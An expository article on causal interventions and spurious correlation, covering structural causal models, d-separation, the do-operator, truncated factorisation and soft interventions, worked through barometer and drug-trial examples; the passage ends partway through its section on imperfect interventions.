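# Causal interventions and spurious correlation: when setting a variable breaks its dependence on other variables

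## Correlation, causal models and what it means to set a variable

A causal intervention sets a variable from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. Scientists intervene because two variables can be correlated even when the first doesn't affect the second. Patients who take a drug may recover more often because the drug works, or because doctors mostly prescribe it to people who would have recovered anyway. Randomised medical trials use interventions to separate these explanations, and more recent experiments use them to test whether a machine-learning system relies on a cause or on something that merely accompanied the cause in its training data. Much of the mathematics dates from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others introduced a notation for setting a variable.

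The usual example is a barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes it from a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When the air pressure drops, the barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. Watching the barometer lets you forecast the storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. Holding the needle up won't prevent the storm either because, as Papineau (1978) observed, the rain would have come after the pressure drop anyway.

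Z is the air pressure, X is the barometer reading, and Y is whether a storm follows. The following record of 1,000 days is invented.

| Air pressure (Z) | Reading (X) | Days | Days with a storm (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 270 | 216 |
| low | high | 30 | 24 |
| high | low | 70 | 7 |
| high | high | 630 | 63 |

The conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that X = x and Y = y both hold, divided by the probability that X = x holds. In a table of counts, this is the share of days with reading x that had a storm. Of the 340 days with a low reading, 223 had a storm, or 66%. Of the 660 days with a high reading, 87 did, or 13%. Across all days, 31% had a storm.

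Two variables are statistically dependent when the probability of one changes with the value of the other, as it does here. They are independent when P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y) for every x. Correlation strictly measures only the linear part of a dependence, but people use the word loosely for any dependence, and the difference matters little here. Dependence has no direction, so storms are more likely on days with a low reading, and low readings are more likely on days with a storm. In the same counts, 72% of storm days had a low reading, compared with 17% of other days.

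### Where dependence comes from

There are five main ways for X and Y to end up dependent in a set of data.

- X causes Y. Smoking stains teeth, so smokers have yellower teeth than non-smokers.
- Y causes X. Swap the names in the smoking example and tooth colour now predicts smoking. As Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, remark, whitening someone's teeth will still not change whether they smoke.
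- X and Y have a common cause, as the barometer and the storm do.
- Someone has selected the cases by a common effect of X and Y. If a college admits applicants who are either clever or athletic, the two traits will tend to exclude each other among its students even if they are unrelated in the population.
- Chance. In a small sample two unrelated variables can easily line up, and a search through a large number of pairs will turn up some that do.

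Peters and colleagues add a similar case. Two quantities that both grow exponentially over the same years will look dependent even if there is no link between them, because the usual tests assume that each observation is an independent draw.

The third case has misled careful people. In 1999 Quinn and colleagues reported that children who slept with a night light were more often short-sighted. They wrote that their study did not establish a causal link, but suggested that a lack of darkness might contribute. Somebody filed a patent based on the finding. Peters and colleagues recount that two other groups then traced the correlation to the parents. Short-sighted parents are more likely to leave a light on, and their children are more likely to inherit short sight.

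In 1956, Hans Reichenbach proposed a general principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. This is plausible for two geysers a mile apart that keep erupting at the same moment, since something underground probably drives both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010) concludes that the principle does not seem to hold universally. Correlations that arise from selection or chance are reason enough to be careful when applying it to raw data.

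A harder problem is that one often cannot tell from the data which case one is in. Peters and colleagues imagine two genes, A and B, whose activity correlates with a bodily trait in the same way. When either gene's activity is around 6, the trait is very probably between 12 and 16. Gene A influences the trait, but gene B only shares a cause with it, perhaps a third gene. Deleting gene A, which sets its activity to 0, therefore changes the trait drastically, while deleting gene B has no effect on it. The joint distribution of activity and trait (the probability of every combination of values) is the same for both genes, so a researcher could not predict from any number of such observations which deletion would change the trait.

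A dependence between X and Y is spurious when it is not due to X affecting Y, as in the gene B case. The label is relative to the question being asked. Tooth colour reliably predicts smoking, and the dependence is spurious only for someone who hopes to reduce smoking by whitening teeth.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

Probabilities alone don't determine what would happen if somebody changed a variable. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces the first attempt to express causation mathematically to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Wright would write the severity of a symptom as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u is everything else that affects the symptom. But the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which suggests that the symptom causes the disease, so Wright drew an arrow from disease to symptom next to the equation.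 Many authors now show the direction in the equation itself by replacing the equals sign with :=, which programmers use for assignment, to mean that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse.

A structural causal model is a set of such equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable as some function of its direct causes, called its parents, and of a random disturbance that stands for whatever the model leaves out. In the basic version the disturbances are independent of one another. For the barometer:

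- Z := U₁ (air pressure)
- X := f(Z, U₂) (reading)
- Y := g(Z, U₃) (storm)

Drawing values for the three disturbances and working through the equations from causes to effects simulates one day. Over many simulated days, the dependence between X and Y becomes visible, although neither appears in the other's equation.

The model's causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its effect, which here gives X ← Z → Y. A variable's descendants are all the variables you can reach from it by following arrows forwards. (Some authors, though not Peters and colleagues, count a variable among its own descendants.) The usual theory also rules out loops, so following arrows forwards never leads back to the start.

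A cause is direct only relative to the variables in the model. A pressure drop brings rain by making water vapour condense, so if the model also had a variable for condensation, pressure would become an indirect cause of rain.

Pearl locates a graph's causal assumptions in its missing arrows, because omitting an arrow assumes there is no effect, while drawing one only allows for an effect of unknown size. The strongest assumption in the barometer graph is that the reading, X, has no effect on the storm, Y, so there is no arrow from X to Y. Leaving the disturbances unconnected also assumes that they are independent. If a modeller forgot about air pressure and kept only the reading and the storm, pressure would become part of both disturbances and make them correlated. Modellers commonly mark such a cause outside the model with a double-headed arrow, X ↔ Y.

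In a causal graph, a confounder is a common cause of X and Y that makes them dependent. Pearl objects to defining it statistically, as any third variable associated with both, because a variable on a causal path from X to Y is also associated with both but doesn't confound them. Gum disease might be such a variable if brushing one's teeth prevents heart disease by keeping the gums healthy. To distinguish it from a confounder, one has to know or assume which way the arrows in the graph run.

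### Chains, forks and colliders

In a causal graph, causes act only in the direction of the arrows, but information travels both ways, since one can infer a cause from its effect as well as an effect from its cause. Shalizi (2016), in *Graphical Causal Models*, treats this difference as central to the subject. A path is therefore any route along the arrows, whichever way they point, that visits no variable twice. Three consecutive variables on a path form one of three shapes.

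In a chain, A → B → C, the outer variables are dependent, but they become independent once the middle one is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill in which the knob sets the gas level and the gas level, given a spark, sets the flame. The position of the knob helps predict the flame only if the gas level isn't already known.

A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way. The barometer reading and the storm are dependent through the pressure. In the table, a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days whether the reading is low (216 of 270) or high (24 of 30), and on 10% of high-pressure days for either reading. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

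Unlike in a chain or a fork, the outer variables in a collider, A → B ← C, are independent until we learn the middle one, which makes them dependent. Pearl's illustration is two tosses of a coin and a witness who reports that at least one landed tails. Before the report, each toss independently has a probability of 1/2 of being tails. After it, the probability for the first toss rises to 2/3. If we then learn that the second toss was heads, the first must be tails, and if the second was tails, the probability for the first returns to 1/2. Neither toss affects the other, but the report makes them dependent by ruling out two heads, one of the four possible combinations. In the same way, cleverness and athletic ability become dependent among the students admitted to a college that accepts applicants with either trait.

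These facts combine into a rule for paths of any length. A set S of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in S. Descendants matter because they carry some information about the collider. If S blocks every path between X and Y, a condition called d-separation, then X and Y are independent given S. An unblocked path usually produces dependence, but the contributions of two paths can cancel exactly. Researchers often assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

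Shalizi has an example that needs the whole rule. Suppose asbestos causes cancer, and smoking causes both cancer, by way of tar in the lungs, and yellow teeth. The only path between asbestos and yellow teeth runs

asbestos → cancer ← tar ← smoking → yellow teeth

and the collider at cancer blocks it, so the two are independent. An analyst who "controls for" cancer opens the path. A regression of tooth colour on asbestos exposure then shows an effect, which grows more statistically significant as the data accumulate, even though no change in anyone's exposure would alter anyone's teeth. More data will not help with a mistake of this kind.

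### Seeing and setting

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it deletes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of X.

Suppose the grill's gas is connected, the knob is at 3 (high), someone has pressed the igniter and the meat is on. The equations then give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. The intervention do(flame = 1), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests carrying out by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match, makes the meat come out rare. The gas level and the knob stay at 3, because the intervention removes the equation that tied the flame to them, and changing the flame now affects only its descendants. By contrast, a cook who merely saw a low flame on a working grill would rightly conclude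 that somebody had turned the knob down.

P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)) are different probabilities. The first describes Y in the cases where the usual mechanisms gave X the value x. The second describes what Y would be if X were set to x in every case, regardless of its causes. In Shalizi's terms, conditioning selects a sub-population of the existing population, while an intervention produces a new population.

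Seeing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, but setting the reading has no effect on it. The barometer reads low on 340 days, most of them days of low pressure, and the probability of a storm on those days is 66%. Forcing the needle down every morning makes the reading low on all 1,000 days, whatever the pressure. There are still 300 low-pressure days, with 240 storms, and 700 high-pressure days, with 70, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) is 31%. Forcing the needle up also gives 31%.

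Setting a variable to a value and observing that value sometimes lead to the same prediction about another variable. Peters and colleagues give a model in which a cause C is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and its effect is E := 4C + U, where U is an independent disturbance with the same distribution as C. Because C and E have no common cause, setting C to 2 and observing that C is 2 both give E a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. Predictions about C, however, depend on whether E is set or observed. Observing that E is 2 shifts the mean of C from 0 to 8/17 and reduces its variance from 1 to 1/17. Setting E to 2, or to any other value, doesn't change the distribution of C.

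A variable fixed at a single value cannot correlate with anything, so testing whether Y depends on X under intervention requires setting X to different values. One can compare P(Y | do(X = x)) across values of x, or set X at random and check whether Y depends on it. If it does, X has a causal effect on Y.

"From outside" carries real weight in all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who freely sets the barometer dial, but looks up the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The dial then goes on predicting storms. A free human action is therefore no guarantee of an intervention, and no human need be involved. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock list what an intervention on X must satisfy if it is to test whether X causes Y:

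- it alone determines X;
- it does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X;
- it does not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route;
- it leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the route from X to Y.

Real manipulations can fall short of this. Soft interventions change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, and fat-hand interventions change other relevant variables along with the target.

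The definition of do(X = x) also assumes that one equation can change while the others stay the same. This assumption is called modularity, and Pearl and the econometricians before him describe such equations as autonomous. In the barometer case, it means that pushing the needle does not change how pressure produces storms, which nobody doubts. The assumption is less safe in a body, an economy or a trained neural network, where the parts may adjust to one another. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks for causal reasoning, also describes structural models as emphasising that mechanisms stay the same under intervention. Observational data cannot establish that they do, and Pearl states that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test.

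If we assume modularity, the graph should show in advance what setting a variable will do, including which dependences will survive. Forcing the needle destroyed the dependence between the reading and the storm, but setting C in the two-variable model did not remove the dependence between C and E.

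## Why setting a variable cancels its dependence on its causes

Forcing the barometer needle down did not change the air pressure, and pouring kerosene on the grill did not change the gas level or the knob. Both are cases of a general result. In a structural causal model without loops, setting X leaves the probability of every non-descendant of X as it was:

P(N | do(X = x)) = P(N), for every non-descendant N and every value x.

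The causes of X are all non-descendants of X, because a cause that was also an effect of X would create a loop. Anything else those causes influence is also a non-descendant, unless X influences it too. The result therefore applies to both the air pressure and the storm, so a dependence that comes only from a common cause disappears when somebody sets X.

We can show this without probabilities. If we start from the equation for N and keep replacing each parent with its own equation until only disturbances remain, X never appears, because N is not a descendant of X. N therefore depends only on the disturbances of variables other than X, so replacing the equation for X does not change N. For example, the air pressure on a given morning is the same whether or not somebody is holding the barometer's needle.

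The proof with probabilities is longer, but it also gives a formula for what happens to the descendants of X and shows exactly where observing X differs from setting it.

### Factoring, deleting and summing out

List the variables so that every cause comes before its effects. The rules of probability allow us to write any joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable, each giving the probability of that variable given everything earlier in the list. In a causal model most of what comes earlier is redundant. Once we know a variable's parents, only its own disturbance still affects it, and that disturbance is independent of everything earlier. So

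P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. Pearl calls this the causal Markov condition. For the barometer, with pressure Z, reading X and storm Y, it gives P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z). The probability of low pressure, a low reading and a storm is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216, which matches the 216 such days in the invented record of 1,000.

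The intervention do(X = x) replaces one equation. The new model still has no loops and its disturbances are still independent, so its distribution factors in the same way. By modularity the other equations are as they were, and so are their factors. The factor for X has become 1 for the chosen value and 0 for any other. We can therefore delete it and put x wherever X appears as a parent:

P(all the other variables | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X, with X = x.

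This formula is called the truncated factorisation. For the barometer, it leaves P(z) P(y | z). The probability of low pressure and a storm occurring together is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which matches the earlier count of 240 such days in 1,000.

The variables other than X are either descendants of X or non-descendants. A non-descendant's parents are all non-descendants, because any variable with X or one of X's descendants as a parent is itself a descendant. So neither x nor any descendant appears in the non-descendants' factors. We find the probability of the non-descendants alone by summing the product over all values of the descendants, starting with the descendant that comes last in the list. No other variable has it as a parent, so it appears only in its own factor, which sums to 1 over its possible values and drops out. The descendant before it is now last, so its factor drops out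 in the same way, and this repeats until only the non-descendants' factors remain.

Applying the same steps to the original distribution removes the descendants' factors and then the factor for X, whose probabilities also add up to 1. The remaining product is the same in both cases, so P(N | do(X = x)) = P(N).

One of Pearl's examples has three background variables with a less simple structure:

P(z₁) P(z₂) P(z₃ | z₁, z₂) P(x | z₁, z₃) P(y | z₂, z₃, x).

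Setting X deletes the fourth factor. Summing over y removes the fifth, leaving P(z₁) P(z₂) P(z₃ | z₁, z₂), which is the joint distribution of the three variables before X was set. So the result holds for the non-descendants jointly as well as individually. Setting X doesn't change how they depend on each other, so storms still follow low pressure when somebody holds the needle still.

The proof also holds when nobody has measured the non-descendants or knows what they are. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, borrows an example from the statistician William Cochran, in which farmers fumigate soil to raise oat yields by controlling eelworms. The farmers choose which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which is unknown. Comparing fumigated and unfumigated plots could therefore mislead, however many plots there were. Assigning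 the fumigant at random would give last year's eelworm population the same distribution in both groups of plots, even though nobody had measured it.

### How conditioning differs

When we observe X = x, Bayes's rule gives P(z | x) = P(z) P(x | z) / P(x). The factor P(x | z) makes the reading evidence about the pressure, so a low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 30% to 79% (270 of 340 days). Setting X by forcing the needle down deletes that factor, so the probability stays at 30%.

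Conditioning and setting also reweight the cases with X = x differently. Conditioning divides the probability of each case by P(x), which scales them all up equally. Setting divides it by P(x | the parents of X), which gives more weight to cases where the parents made x unlikely. For example, the barometer reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. Setting it to low therefore counts each of the 270 low-pressure days with a low reading as 1/0.9 days, and each of the 70 high-pressure days with a low reading as 10 days. This restores the original 300 low-pressure and 700 high-pressure days. The reweighting can't be done if x never occurs for some values of the parents, because there are no such cases to reweight, even though the model's equations still determine what would happen.

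If X has no parents, the weights agree, so setting X is equivalent to observing it. Peters and colleagues derive this from the truncated factorisation. It explains why setting C and observing C gave the same prediction about E in their two-variable model.

When X does have parents, a variable can be an excellent predictor and yet be useless for changing the thing it predicts. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with a chain:

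- X₁ := U₁
- Y := X₁ + U₂
- X₂ := Y + U₃

The disturbances U₁ and U₂ have variance 1, and U₃ has variance 0.1. The variance of Y is 1 after observing X₁ but only about 0.095 after observing X₂, so X₂ is the better variable to measure for forecasting Y. But Y is a cause of X₂, so setting X₂ does not change the distribution of Y, while raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit.

### The proof from the graph

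The causal graph gives the same result without algebra. Consider any path between X and a non-descendant N. If the path begins with an arrow pointing into X (a back-door path), the intervention has deleted that arrow, so the path no longer exists. Otherwise, it begins with an arrow out of X. The later arrows can't all point forwards, because N would then be a descendant of X, so two arrows must meet head to head at some variable on the path. That variable is a collider, and it blocks the path unless the cases have been selected by it or by one of its descendants. Without such selection, every path is either deleted or blocked, so X and N are independent.

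When Y is a descendant of X, the two can remain dependent after the intervention, but only through directed paths, along which every arrow points from X towards Y. The intervention removes the back-door paths, and any path that starts with an arrow out of X and later reverses direction contains a collider, which blocks it. Any remaining dependence is therefore due to X affecting Y.

Pearl's 1995 paper includes a more general version of this argument as the third of three rules for manipulating expressions about interventions. In the simplest case, the rule reduces P(y | do(z)) to P(y) if Y and Z are d-separated in the graph without the arrows into Z. In one of his examples, smoking causes tar deposits in the lungs, which cause cancer, and an unobserved genotype both encourages smoking and causes cancer. Tar is good evidence that somebody smokes. But if an experimenter could set the amount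 of tar, the probability that the person smokes would stay the same, because smoking is not a descendant of tar.

X has no effect on a variable unless a directed path leads from X to it, but X can have no effect even when such a path exists. Suppose Y := 2X + U and W := 3Y − 6X + V. Setting X one unit higher adds 6 to W through Y and subtracts 6 directly, so W is independent of X even when X is set at random. For linear models, Spirtes and colleagues showed that such a cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from continuous distributions. But some systems are designed to cancel disturbances. A good thermostat, for example, turns up the heating on a colder day just enough to keep the room at the same temperature.

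### A constant cannot correlate

A variable held at one value does not correlate with anything, including its causes and effects. If a mechanic clamps a throttle open and records the engine for an hour, the throttle's position will not correlate with the engine's speed, although it largely determines that speed. A lack of correlation while a variable is held at one value is therefore no evidence that the intervention has removed a spurious correlation.

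According to the theorem, P(N | do(X = x)) = P(N), so N has the same distribution for every value x at which X is set. The distribution of Y may change with x. If the mechanic clamped the throttle at several positions, the engine's speed would differ between them, but the weather would not.

The other way to make the comparison is to draw X at random, independently of everything upstream of it. Let q(x) be the probability of drawing x. The joint probability of X = x and N = n is then q(x) P(n | do(X = x)), which, by the theorem, equals q(x) P(n). X and N are therefore independent, so they don't correlate even though X now varies. In the night-light case, suppose researchers randomly assigned each child to darkness, a night light or a lit room. The parents' short sight would then be independent of the lighting, and so would the child's if lighting has no effect on it.

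Peters and colleagues prove that three ways of checking whether X affects Y agree. If P(Y | do(X = x)) differs between any two values of x, then it also differs from the ordinary P(Y) for at least one value, and X and Y are dependent under any random draw that can produce every value of X. The draw must be able to produce every value because an effect may appear only at some of them. For example, a trial that randomises patients between 0 and 5 milligrams of a drug will miss an effect that begins at 50 milligrams. The draw must also be independent of the variables that normally influence X. A lottery that gives sicker patients better odds of treatment is random, but it leaves treatment dependent on sickness.

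### A worked example

Suppose a drug does nothing, but doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a mild form of the illness. Let Z be 1 for a mild case and 0 for a severe one, each with probability 0.5. X is 1 if the patient takes the drug, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. The invented probabilities are

- P(X = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.2
- P(Y = 1 | X, Z) = 0.2 + 0.6Z + aX

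The number a is the drug's effect, and for now it is 0.

Among 1,000 patients, 400 of the 500 mild cases take the drug, and 100 of the 500 severe cases do. Mild cases recover 80% of the time and severe cases 20%, with or without the drug. So 320 + 20 = 340 of the 500 treated patients recover (68%), compared with 80 + 80 = 160 of the 500 untreated patients (32%). The entire observed gap of 0.36 is spurious.

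Under do(X = 1), all 1,000 patients take the drug. There are still 500 mild cases, of which 400 recover, and 500 severe cases, of which 100 recover, so the recovery rate is 50%. The rate is also 50% under do(X = 0), so the gap is 0.

If a = 0.1, the drug adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of recovery. Then 78% of treated patients recover, while the rate for untreated patients stays at 32%. The overall recovery rate would be 60% if everyone got the drug and 50% if no one did.

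| Recovery rate | a = 0 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed with drug, P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Observed without drug, P(Y=1 \| X=0) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| **Observed gap** | **0.36** | **0.46** |
| Everyone given the drug, P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Nobody given the drug, P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Interventional gap** | **0** | **0.10** |

Two formulas produce these figures, and they differ in a single term:

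- P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x), summing over the values of z
- P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summing over the same values

The second is the truncated factorisation with Z summed out. Both formulas use the same recovery rates for each kind of patient and differ only in the mix of patients. Observation compares a treated group that is 80% mild with an untreated group that is 20% mild, while intervention gives both groups the mix in the whole population, 50%. (Anyone who has measured Z can calculate the second formula from observational data, which is the basis of statistical adjustment.)

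The share of mild cases is 0.6 higher among treated patients than among untreated ones, and a mild illness adds 0.6 to the chance of recovery, so the observed gap is a + 0.6 × 0.6 = a + 0.36. The spurious part, 0.36, does not depend on the drug's effect, a. If a were −0.1, meaning the drug harmed everybody who took it, treated patients would still recover more often, by 26 percentage points. If doctors ignored severity and prescribed the drug to half the patients in each severity group, the spurious part would be zero and the observed gap would equal a.

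Setting X at random has the same effect as the doctors' indifference. If a coin flip determines who takes the drug, each group gets about 250 patients of each kind, and with a = 0.1 the groups recover at about 60% and 50%. Randomizing removes the dependence between treatment and severity but preserves the 10-point difference due to the drug.

### The linear case

When all the equations are linear, the spurious part has a simple general formula. Let

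- X = bZ + U
- Y = aX + cZ + V

where Z, U and V are independent. An analyst who plots Y against X and fits a straight line gets the slope Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y gives

Cov(X, Y) = a Var(X) + c Cov(X, Z) = a Var(X) + cb Var(Z),

because V is independent of X. The slope is therefore

a + cb Var(Z) / Var(X).

The first term is the effect of X on Y. The second is the spurious part, which comes from the back-door path X ← Z → Y. It is zero only if b or c is zero or Z doesn't vary. It is negative when Z pushes X and Y in opposite directions, so a confounder can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. It also shrinks toward zero as U contributes more of the variation in X. If b = 2, c = 3, and Z and U both have variance 1, Var(X) is 5 and the spurious part is 6/5 = 1.2. If the variance of U rises to 21, Var(X) is 25 and the spurious part falls to 0.24.

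Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, computes such covariances directly from the graph with a method Sewall Wright developed in 1921. The method multiplies the coefficients along each path without a collider by the variance of the variable from which the path starts, then adds up the results. The path X → Y contributes a Var(X), and X ← Z → Y contributes cb Var(Z). After an intervention on X, only the directed paths remain, so raising the set value of X by one unit raises the mean of Y by a.

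If an experimenter randomises X, the equation X = bZ + U no longer applies. Cov(X, Z) becomes zero, the second term disappears and the slope is a. Randomisation also removes confounding that the model doesn't represent as a variable. If U and V are correlated because of a cause nobody has thought of, the observational slope has a further spurious term, Cov(U, V) / Var(X). This term disappears too, because U no longer affects X.

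The formula also holds for the medical example, even though its variables take only the values 0 and 1. The probability of taking the drug is 0.6 higher in mild cases than in severe ones, so b = 0.6, and c is also 0.6. Z and X both have variance 0.25, so the spurious part is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 0.36, as before.

The coefficient a means the same thing with or without the experiment. Pearl reported in 1995 that statisticians had generally distrusted structural equations, partly because it was hard to imagine an experiment whose outcome such an equation would constrain. He answered that a is the rate at which the mean of Y changes with x when somebody holds X at x. Correlated disturbances can make a hard to estimate from observational data, but they don't change its meaning. The regression slope, by contrast, depends on how X got its values.

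### Wiping out equations

Economists had the idea of modifying an equation to represent an intervention long before there was a notation for it. In a 1943 paper in *Econometrica* (volume 11, issue 1), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo considered systems of simultaneous equations, such as one equation for supply and one for demand, and asked what each equation means as a statement about the economy. He answered that an economist who writes down such an equation has a hypothetical experiment in mind.

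Scholars still disagree about how to describe Haavelmo's achievement. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) credits him with first recognising that economic models can guide policy, and presents the later causal calculus as growing out of that insight. *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo* (Heckman and Pinto, 2015) calls his papers of 1943 and 1944 the first rigorous treatment of causality. In their account, Haavelmo defined causal quantities through hypothetical models that vary some inputs and hold all the others fixed, which gave a precise meaning to the economist Alfred Marshall's phrase "other things being equal". On this reading, the basic operation is varying an input rather than deleting an equation. Both operations give the same result in the linear model above, since varying X while holding Z and V fixed also changes Y by *a* for each unit change in X.

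Robert Strotz and Herman Wold made the deletion explicit in 1960. To represent a government that fixes a price, they "wiped out" the equation that normally determined the price and put the fixed value in its place. They also considered models with feedback, in which price and quantity affect each other. Deleting an equation still makes sense in such a model, as Pearl noted in 1995, but one has to check that the remaining equations have a stable solution. The factorisation proof doesn't carry over directly, because variables in a loop can't be listed with every cause before its effects.

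The epidemiologist James Robins derived the formula differently in 1986, while studying mortality among workers with long exposure to a hazard. Workers whose health fails tend to leave the job, so those with the longest exposure are often unusually healthy. Workers' health at each point may also depend on their earlier exposure. Robins needed to predict the effect of a whole sequence of exposures, and he set up the problem with trees of possible events instead of equations. In the notation used here, his G-computation formula deletes the factor for each exposure that somebody sets and keeps the factors for health in between.

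Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines represented wiping out the equation for X as deleting the arrows into X in a graph in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Their Manipulation Theorem gives the resulting distribution. They mention that the statistician Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991. Pearl's 1995 paper combined the deleted equation, the deleted arrows and the deleted factor in a single account. Pearl wrote an intervention as set(x), or with a check mark over the x, where later work uses do(x). The truncated factorisation, the G-computation formula and the Manipulation Theorem are three names for the same result, which people working on different problems reached separately.

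### The intervention as a variable

One can also describe an intervention without deleting anything. Pearl used this alternative in 1993, and described it two years later as equivalent to changing the equations. Add to the model a new variable I, with no parents and a single arrow into X. It works like a switch. When I is off, X follows its usual equation. When I has the value x, X takes that value and ignores its usual causes:

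- X := f(parents of X, U) if I = off
- X := I otherwise

Since I has no parents, setting it and observing it give the same distribution over the other variables. The effect of an intervention is therefore an ordinary conditional probability in the enlarged model: P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | I = x). It doesn't matter how likely each value of I is, as long as each has nonzero probability.

This version keeps the back-door paths in the graph and relies on a collider instead of deleting arrows. The path from the switch to the severity of the illness, I → X ← Z, is blocked because its arrows meet at X, so I and Z are independent. The non-descendant result is now an ordinary statement of independence: I is independent of every variable that is not a descendant of X.

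Learning the value of X opens the path. Suppose a patient took the drug. If the switch was off, a doctor chose the treatment, and the probability that the illness is mild is 0.8. If the switch was set to 1, the patient would have received the drug regardless of severity, and the probability is 0.5. The switch's position and the severity of the illness are therefore dependent among patients who took the drug, although they are independent among patients in general.

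The enlarged graph also shows which conditional probabilities an intervention leaves unchanged. Peters and colleagues give the rule that if A is independent of I given B, then P(A | B) is the same whether the switch is on or off. Given X alone, recovery depends on the switch because the path I → X ← Z → Y is open. With a = 0.1, 78% of treated patients recover when the switch is off and 60% when it is set to 1. Conditioning on Z as well blocks the path again, so patients with mild cases who take the drug recover 90% of the time whether the switch is off or set to 1.

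With records from both positions of the switch, we can test these independences using ordinary statistics. If air pressure differed by more than chance would explain between days when somebody held the barometer needle and days when nobody did, then either holding the needle affected the pressure or something related to the pressure influenced when somebody held it.

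## When an intervention leaves a spurious correlation in place

Setting X removes its spurious dependence on Y only if the manipulation cuts the arrows into X and creates no new connection between the two. Many real manipulations don't meet both conditions. A campaign may persuade doctors to prescribe a drug more evenly while leaving the decision to them, and a trial may change patients' expectations along with their medicine.

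Woodward and Hitchcock represent the manipulation as a variable I, such as a coin flip or an experimenter's decision, which acts on X. Each of their conditions rules out a particular arrow in the graph, which helps to locate the fault.

| Condition | Graph that breaks it | Kind of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| I alone determines X | I → X ← Z → Y | soft |
| No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X | X ← I ← Z → Y | conditional |
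| I does not itself affect Y by a route that bypasses X | X ← I → Y | fat-hand |
| I leaves Y's other causes as they were | X ← I → W → Y | fat-hand |

The conditions are relative to a particular Y. Giving half of a group a pill and the other half nothing is probably a good intervention with respect to bone density, but not with respect to pain, because people who expect relief tend to report less pain. None of the conditions is about whether X affects Y, so an experimenter can check them before knowing whether it does. Pearl's definition, by contrast, requires every other equation to stay the same, including any that connects X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this threatens to be circular if we use interventions to define what it means for X to cause Y.

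### Soft interventions

Eberhardt and Scheines compare two experiments on income in *Interventions and Causal Inference*. In a hard intervention, the experimenter would assign everyone's income at random. This would be enormously expensive, and it would be unethical to leave some people with too little to live on. In a soft intervention, she could add $10,000 a year to each person's income. Income would still depend on education and on parents' income. If having wealthy parents also makes people healthier, income and health would still correlate for that reason.

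A hard intervention replaces P(x | z) in the factorisation with a factor that does not contain z, while a soft intervention replaces it with a different function of z. The soft intervention therefore keeps the back-door path X ← Z → Y, and its effect on the spurious correlation depends on the new function.

Doctors give the drug that does nothing (a = 0) to 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, which creates a spurious gap in recovery of 0.36. If a campaign to treat mild and severe cases more evenly moves these rates to 65% and 35%, the gap falls to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. But if the campaign instead encourages doctors to prescribe the drug more often to everyone, and both rates rise by 10 points to 90% and 30%, the gap grows. Of 1,000 patients, 450 mild and 150 severe cases now take the drug, so 75% of treated patients are mild, compared with 12.5% of untreated patients (50 of 400). The gap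 is 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375, slightly larger than the original 0.36.

In the linear model, adding the same amount to everyone's X changes neither the variance of X nor its covariance with Y, so the spurious part of the slope stays the same. Adding random amounts reduces the spurious part by increasing the variance of X, but no finite increase brings it to zero.

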